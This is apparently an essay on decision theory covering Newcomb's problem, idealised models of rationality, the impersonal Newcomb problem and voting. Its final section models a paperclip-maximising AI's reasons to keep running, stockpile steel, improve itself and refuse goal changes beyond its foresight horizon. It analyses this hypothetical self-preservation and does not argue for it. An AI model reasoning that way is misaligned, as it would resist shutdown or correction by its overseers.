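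People who choose what a decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem may not be following that theory. EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing, and *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* tested whether two-boxers reason as causal theorists do. A causal theorist takes the $1,000, but if she woke up the next day with no memory of her choice, she would hope to hear that she had refused it, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the money said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it. Some of them may only have wanted to be consistent with the answer they had just given, but few seem to have reasoned as causal theorists do.

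A person may also give some weight to both arguments, as Nozick did by the 1990s. One simple way to do this is to take a weighted average of the two theories' values, with weight w on EDT and 1 − w on CDT. One-boxing then comes out ahead when:

w × (2R − 1) × M > K

If the predictor's reliability R is 0.99 and someone gives causal and evidential decision theory equal weight, she takes one box as long as the transparent box holds less than $490,000. A pure causal theorist would switch to taking both boxes at the same sum if she thought there was a 49 per cent chance that her choice affected the opaque box. We could not tell these two people apart by varying the amount in the transparent box and watching what they chose, so we would have to ask them what they believed about the predictor.

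## From invented agents to advice for real ones

A reader can accept every stipulation in Newcomb's problem, work out what the decider should do, and still not know whether the answer applies to her own choices. Nobody will offer her boxes that a near-perfect predictor has filled. To find out, she has to know which invented features the answer depends on and whether it still holds when ordinary ones replace them.

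### Norms and convenient falsehoods

Even without a predictor, expected utility theory describes agents unlike any real person. In *Normative Models and Their Success*, Beck and Jahn (2021) list four assumptions it makes about preferences: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery offering A to an otherwise identical lottery offering B. Continuity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

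Real people violate all four axioms. Beck and Jahn think only transitivity can confidently be called a requirement of rationality. Philosophers have long disputed independence, and Beck and Jahn regard continuity, and in most cases completeness, as "descriptive idealisations", false statements about people that make the mathematics easier. Continuity lets a theorist place a trip to Bangkok exactly three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in a traveller's order of preference, but a traveller who can't say whether the right figure is 74 or 76 per cent hasn't made a mistake.

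Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, argues that philosophers who represent belief and choice mathematically are best understood as building models, as physicists do when they study motion on a frictionless plane. His main example is the Bayesian model, in which an agent's credences obey the laws of probability, so the agent is certain of every logical truth. If rationality required such certainty, mathematicians would have been irrational not to be sure of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it, which Roussos thinks is plainly wrong. A more believable norm is that people should not be less confident of a conclusion than of a premise they know entails it. The model simplifies by assuming that the agent knows all entailments.

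On this view, a philosopher can use the model without believing that people ought to be logically omniscient, as long as she says which of its features to ignore. Roussos compares this to the key of a map, which shows that a blue line represents a motorway, so that drivers don't expect the road itself to be blue.

### How a false description could guide anyone

Beck and Jahn describe a 2001 experiment in which economists asked people to compare medical treatments. Some treatments would add a fixed number of years to the patient's life, while others might add more but might also kill the patient at once. The economists fitted each person's answers to a model of how people actually choose. From that they derived an expected utility model of the same person and used it to work out how she should have ranked the treatments. But she doesn't have the complete and continuous preferences that the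 second model assumes, so it isn't obvious why she should follow the advice.

One answer compares the model to an argument. If you ought to live healthily, and you can't do so without exercise, then you ought to exercise. But this argument fails if the premise about exercise is false, and the model contains assumptions that its makers know to be false. A defender can say that the assumptions are close enough to the truth. Beck and Jahn reply that "close enough" depends on the model's purpose, which here is to give good advice. To judge whether the assumptions are close enough, we would already have to know which advice was good, which is what we wanted to learn from the model.

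They prefer a more modest account, in which a model captures a pattern in judgements we already have good reason to accept and extends it to cases where we are unsure. Roussos objects that they give no reason to expect the pattern to continue and no way to tell where it stops. EDT and CDT illustrate the difficulty, since both fit our settled judgements about umbrellas and stolen coats but give opposite answers in Newcomb's problem. We therefore can't use their success in the settled cases to choose between them.

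*The Normative Impotence of Ideal Models* reaches the harsher conclusion that ideal models of rational agency are superfluous. This seems too strong, because a doctor could compare a patient's answers with the model, discover that the patient had valued the same extra years of life differently in two questions, and ask which answer she meant.

### Removing one idealisation at a time

De-idealisation means weakening an idealised assumption step by step to see whether the conclusion survives. Weirich illustrates it by letting the temperature vary in Boyle's law, P₁V₁ = P₂V₂, which then becomes:

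P₁V₁/T₁ = P₂V₂/T₂

According to Boyle's law, doubling a gas's volume at constant temperature halves its pressure. If its absolute temperature doubles too, the pressure stays the same. Expansion still tends to lower the pressure, but the rise in temperature cancels the effect. A good idealisation lets us identify such a tendency, which we can then expect to operate in the real world alongside others.

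Weirich applies the method to choice. He begins with an agent who knows what each option would lead to, and who should therefore choose the option with the best result. He then replaces this knowledge with probabilities, so that she should maximise expected utility. The first rule is a special case of the second, because the expected utility of a result that is certain is just its utility.

Weirich next limits how many considerations the agent can take into account without effort. She can save work by ignoring whatever would be the same whichever option she chose. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, needn't consider the Battle of Hastings. He argues that this shortcut won't change how she ranks her options. But he assumes CDT, and his shortcut excludes all past events, which would include the predictor's forecast. An evidential theorist can't exclude the forecast, because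 each act is evidence of a different one. Using the shortcut in Newcomb's problem would therefore settle it in favour of two-boxing.

Roussos is pessimistic about de-idealisation, because realistic models are hard to build and scientists often can't remove their own idealisations. He also warns that some results hold only if an assumption is exactly true. For example, majority voting can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. William Gehrlein's simulations suggested that cycles become more likely as the population grows, but he assumed that every ranking of the candidates was equally common. Christian List later proved that if the rankings depart from this assumption in suitable systematic ways, even slightly, the chance of a cycle shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

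### Agents short of time and memory

Advice that suits an ideal agent may be bad for a real one. Someone with a perfect memory doesn't need a shopping list, but a forgetful person who followed her example would miss some items.

Deliberation also takes time. Suppose comparing every available flight would take a traveller three hours and save her $30 on average. If she values an hour at more than $10, she should book the first acceptable flight. But estimating the likely saving takes time too, so at some point she has to rely on a habit or a guess.

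Weirich allows for this by treating an irrational choice as one that deserves blame. A person has a good excuse for missing the best option if she couldn't identify it, or if the decision wasn't important enough to justify the effort. An easier method can remove the excuse. For example, she has less excuse for overpaying for a flight once a website sorts flights by price.

The Philosophers' Magazine raises a more serious doubt about theories of rationality that philosophers develop in the armchair. Evidence taken to show that poor people reason badly might instead show that these theories are wrong for people living in poverty. For example, a shopper who buys small packets of rice at a higher price per kilo may be choosing well if a large packet would leave her without the bus fare to work. Calling her wasteful leaves the bus fare out of the table of outcomes, and correcting that mistake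 doesn't require changing the theory. But if poverty also leaves people less attention for each decision, theorists have to change their assumptions about the agent.

### Whether to accept the hypothetical

Some people respond to a thought experiment by rejecting its terms, like the readers who wanted to scan Newcomb's boxes. The blogger Scott Alexander recommends considering the "least convenient possible world", where no such way out would work. Suppose a woman says she would take both boxes because the predictor must be a fraud. She should ask herself what she would do if she knew it was genuine. If she would still take both, her suspicion was not the real reason for her choice. Forum writers who ask others not to "fight the hypothetical" also want to find out which principle someone holds.

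Critics reply that people develop their intuitions in ordinary life and shouldn't trust them where ordinary facts no longer hold. Practising on fiction may even do harm, because someone who has worked through dozens of stories about honest and nearly infallible predictors might find real claims of foresight more believable than they should. Neal defends the study of Newcomb's problem but partly shares the worry about intuition. He thinks people have no reliable intuition to guide them without a concrete picture of how the predictor works. He therefore describes a predictor that someone could actually build, and insists that nobody can avoid answering by calling the case bizarre.

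Whether we can set aside an unrealistic case depends on what the theory claims. If EDT is supposed to hold for every possible choice, a single coherent case in which it gives bad advice refutes it, however unlikely the case is. If EDT is only a model of everyday decisions, Roussos's view implies that a counterexample from outside its intended range doesn't count against it directly. But its defenders would have to state that range in advance, or they could exclude any awkward case. Someone who only wants advice about her pension can dismiss Newcomb's problem, but most philosophers who defend EDT or CDT can't easily do so, because they are trying to say what rationality requires in general.

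### A less ideal predictor

Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics* points out that the size of an idealisation depends on what is being modelled. Ignoring the air makes little difference for a baseball dropped from a low height, but a large difference for a feather. Similarly, raising a predictor's accuracy from 99.99 per cent to 100 per cent adds only $100 to EDT's value for one-boxing. In Parfit's hitchhiker the same change matters much more, because if the driver never errs, we can't consistently imagine a hitchhiker who reaches town and doesn't pay.

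EDT and CDT can still disagree about Newcomb's problem when the predictor is much less accurate, but not when the decider has more than a slight suspicion that her choice determines what is in the opaque box. As before, EDT recommends one box when 2R − 1 is above K/M, and CDT does so when her credence that her choice determines the contents is above K/M. The theories therefore disagree only if 2R − 1 is above K/M and that credence is below it. If the opaque box holds $1 million, a larger sum in the transparent box raises both thresholds.

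| Sum in the transparent box | Accuracy above which EDT recommends one box | Suspicion above which CDT does too |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | 0.505 | 1% |
| $100,000 | 0.55 | 10% |

Few people could be 99.9 per cent sure that a stranger with a million dollars wasn't tricking them in this way, so with Nozick's prizes both theories might advise a real person to take one box. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead, the theories could disagree at realistic levels of doubt and accuracy, such as when she has a 5 per cent suspicion of this trick and the predictor is right only 77 per cent of the time.

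### The impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem simplifies the predictor further. The predictor fills all the deciders' opaque boxes if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them empty. The deciders know that a proportion R of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice. Neal suggests using a population people know little about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week.

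Suppose R is 0.8. A decider with no other information gives each possibility a credence of one half. If she considers herself typical, her chance of taking one box is 0.8 in a population that favours one-boxing and 0.2 in a population that favours two-boxing. By Bayes' theorem:

Pr(full, given one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

To see why, imagine ten people from each kind of population. Eight of the first ten take one box, and so do two of the second ten. Eight of these ten one-boxers have a full box. Similarly, a two-boxer has a 0.8 chance of finding the box empty. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, as it would with an ordinary predictor of this accuracy. CDT recommends taking both boxes.

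The forecast is right about everyone in the majority and no one else. Since two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers from the same population, Neal concludes that one-boxers can't ask two-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?" here. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers poor only because each takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority will do.

An evidential theorist can answer by comparing people across populations. In a sample of 100 people from each kind of population, the 100 one-boxers average $800,000 and the 100 two-boxers average $201,000. The decider doesn't know which kind of population she belongs to, so the people in this sample share her evidence, and Ahmed and Price hold that she should compare herself with people who do. Neal considers a similar comparison between groups of prisoners and correctly replies that nobody can choose which group she is in, but evidential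 theorists don't believe that anyone can.

### Prisoners and voters

Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is more like the impersonal problem than the original one. He gives two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, the payoffs that Lewis used to compare the dilemma with Newcomb's problem. Sue's choice may be some guide to Alice's, but it would be just as good a guide to the choice of any other embezzler of the same type, so it isn't a forecast about Alice in particular.

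Alice's own choice is still evidence about Sue's. Suppose Alice knows roughly what she would have learned from watching 20 similar people, half of whom cooperated. If she counts herself as one more observation, the chance that Sue cooperates is 11/21 if Alice cooperates and 10/21 if she defects. The difference is almost 5 percentage points, and with these payoffs EDT recommends cooperating if the difference is more than 0.1 percentage points. Alice would need the equivalent of about 1,000 observations before EDT recommended defecting. CDT recommends defecting in any case. If members of a single population were paired at random, the cooperators would end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors.

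The resemblance is closer still in Neal's example of a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. Opponents can stay at home, since abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Suppose the policy is worth $1,000 to a selfish supporter and voting costs her $20. EDT recommends voting if her decision to vote is strong enough evidence that other supporters will vote to raise the probability of the policy passing by at least 2 percentage points. CDT recommends voting only if her vote has at least a 2 per cent chance of deciding the result, and in a large electorate the chance is far smaller.

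Neal adds an election example in which EDT's recommendation looks worse. A conscientious liberal voter knows that conscientious people mostly support the conservative candidate, and that her own decision is evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about anybody else. Under EDT, she should stay at home, because voting would be evidence that her opponents are voting too. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. A committed evidential theorist could accept it, but could no longer claim that EDT explains why people feel they should vote.

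Ahmed argues that such cases are real Newcomb problems. He considers the objection that Alice already knows her inclinations, so her choice gives her no further evidence. He answers that she and her partner may share a way of deliberating, and she can't know where it leads until she has decided. Neal agrees that EDT and CDT then conflict. The lack of an individual forecast makes no difference to either theory's calculation, so it is unclear why it should matter. Neal's own predictor for the original problem sorts people into categories, and if it used only one category, it would become the impersonal predictor. The two problems therefore differ by degrees, and someone who is confident about one-boxing could extend that verdict to voters, just as Neal extends his verdict on voters to the original problem.

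For many real voters, the assumption of selfishness matters more than the choice of decision theory. Neal cites Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, who showed that voting can make sense for people who care about others. If a victory is worth $50 to each of a million people, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, voting is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to a selfish person. It is worth $50 to someone who values the others' gains as much as her own, so even CDT recommends that she vote if voting costs her less than that.

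### A maximiser with short foresight or several goals

The paperclip maximiser in the earlier calculations made 1,000 paperclips a day and expected to run for ten years. Suppose instead that it can foresee the results of its acts for only a limited time and ignores anything later.

| How far ahead it looks | Paperclips it would give up to keep running | Steel it can use at its present speed | Would it stop for a year to double its speed? |
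|---|---|---|---|
| One day | up to 1,000 | 1 kg | no |
| Three years | up to 1.1 million | 1.1 tonnes | yes |
| Ten years | up to 3.65 million | 3.65 tonnes | yes |

A paperclip maximiser that can foresee only one day ahead still has a reason to survive, but a much weaker one. It has almost no reason to stockpile steel, and a maximiser that looks ahead less than two years has no reason to improve itself. It would also let a programmer change its goal, as long as the change took effect after the period it could foresee. It still wouldn't be safe to leave alone, because it might bend its own spare parts into paperclips today if it can't foresee next month's breakdown.

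A second goal has a different effect from short foresight or a goal that the agent can finish. Suppose the maximiser also values living trees, each as much as w paperclips. It could dig a mine that would provide a tonne of steel, enough for a million paperclips, but would destroy 100 trees. It should dig only if w is below 10,000. It still has a reason to get the steel for paperclips, but its concern for the trees may outweigh that reason. If it also waters the trees, it has a stronger reason to keep running, because both goals now depend on its doing so.

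People often haven't settled how much one goal is worth in terms of another. Roussos discusses similar gaps in belief, and advises against relying on exact figures that would change if the person filled the gaps differently. Suppose the maximiser has settled only that a tree is worth between 5,000 and 20,000 paperclips. The trees lost to the mine would be worth between 500,000 and 2 million paperclips, so it can't tell whether digging is worthwhile. Collecting a tonne of scrap steel without harming any trees is better at every value in the range. Similarly, a person with unsettled priorities usually has good reason to look after her health, but she can't decide whether to take a better-paid job that leaves less time for her friends just by knowing that money is useful for most goals.
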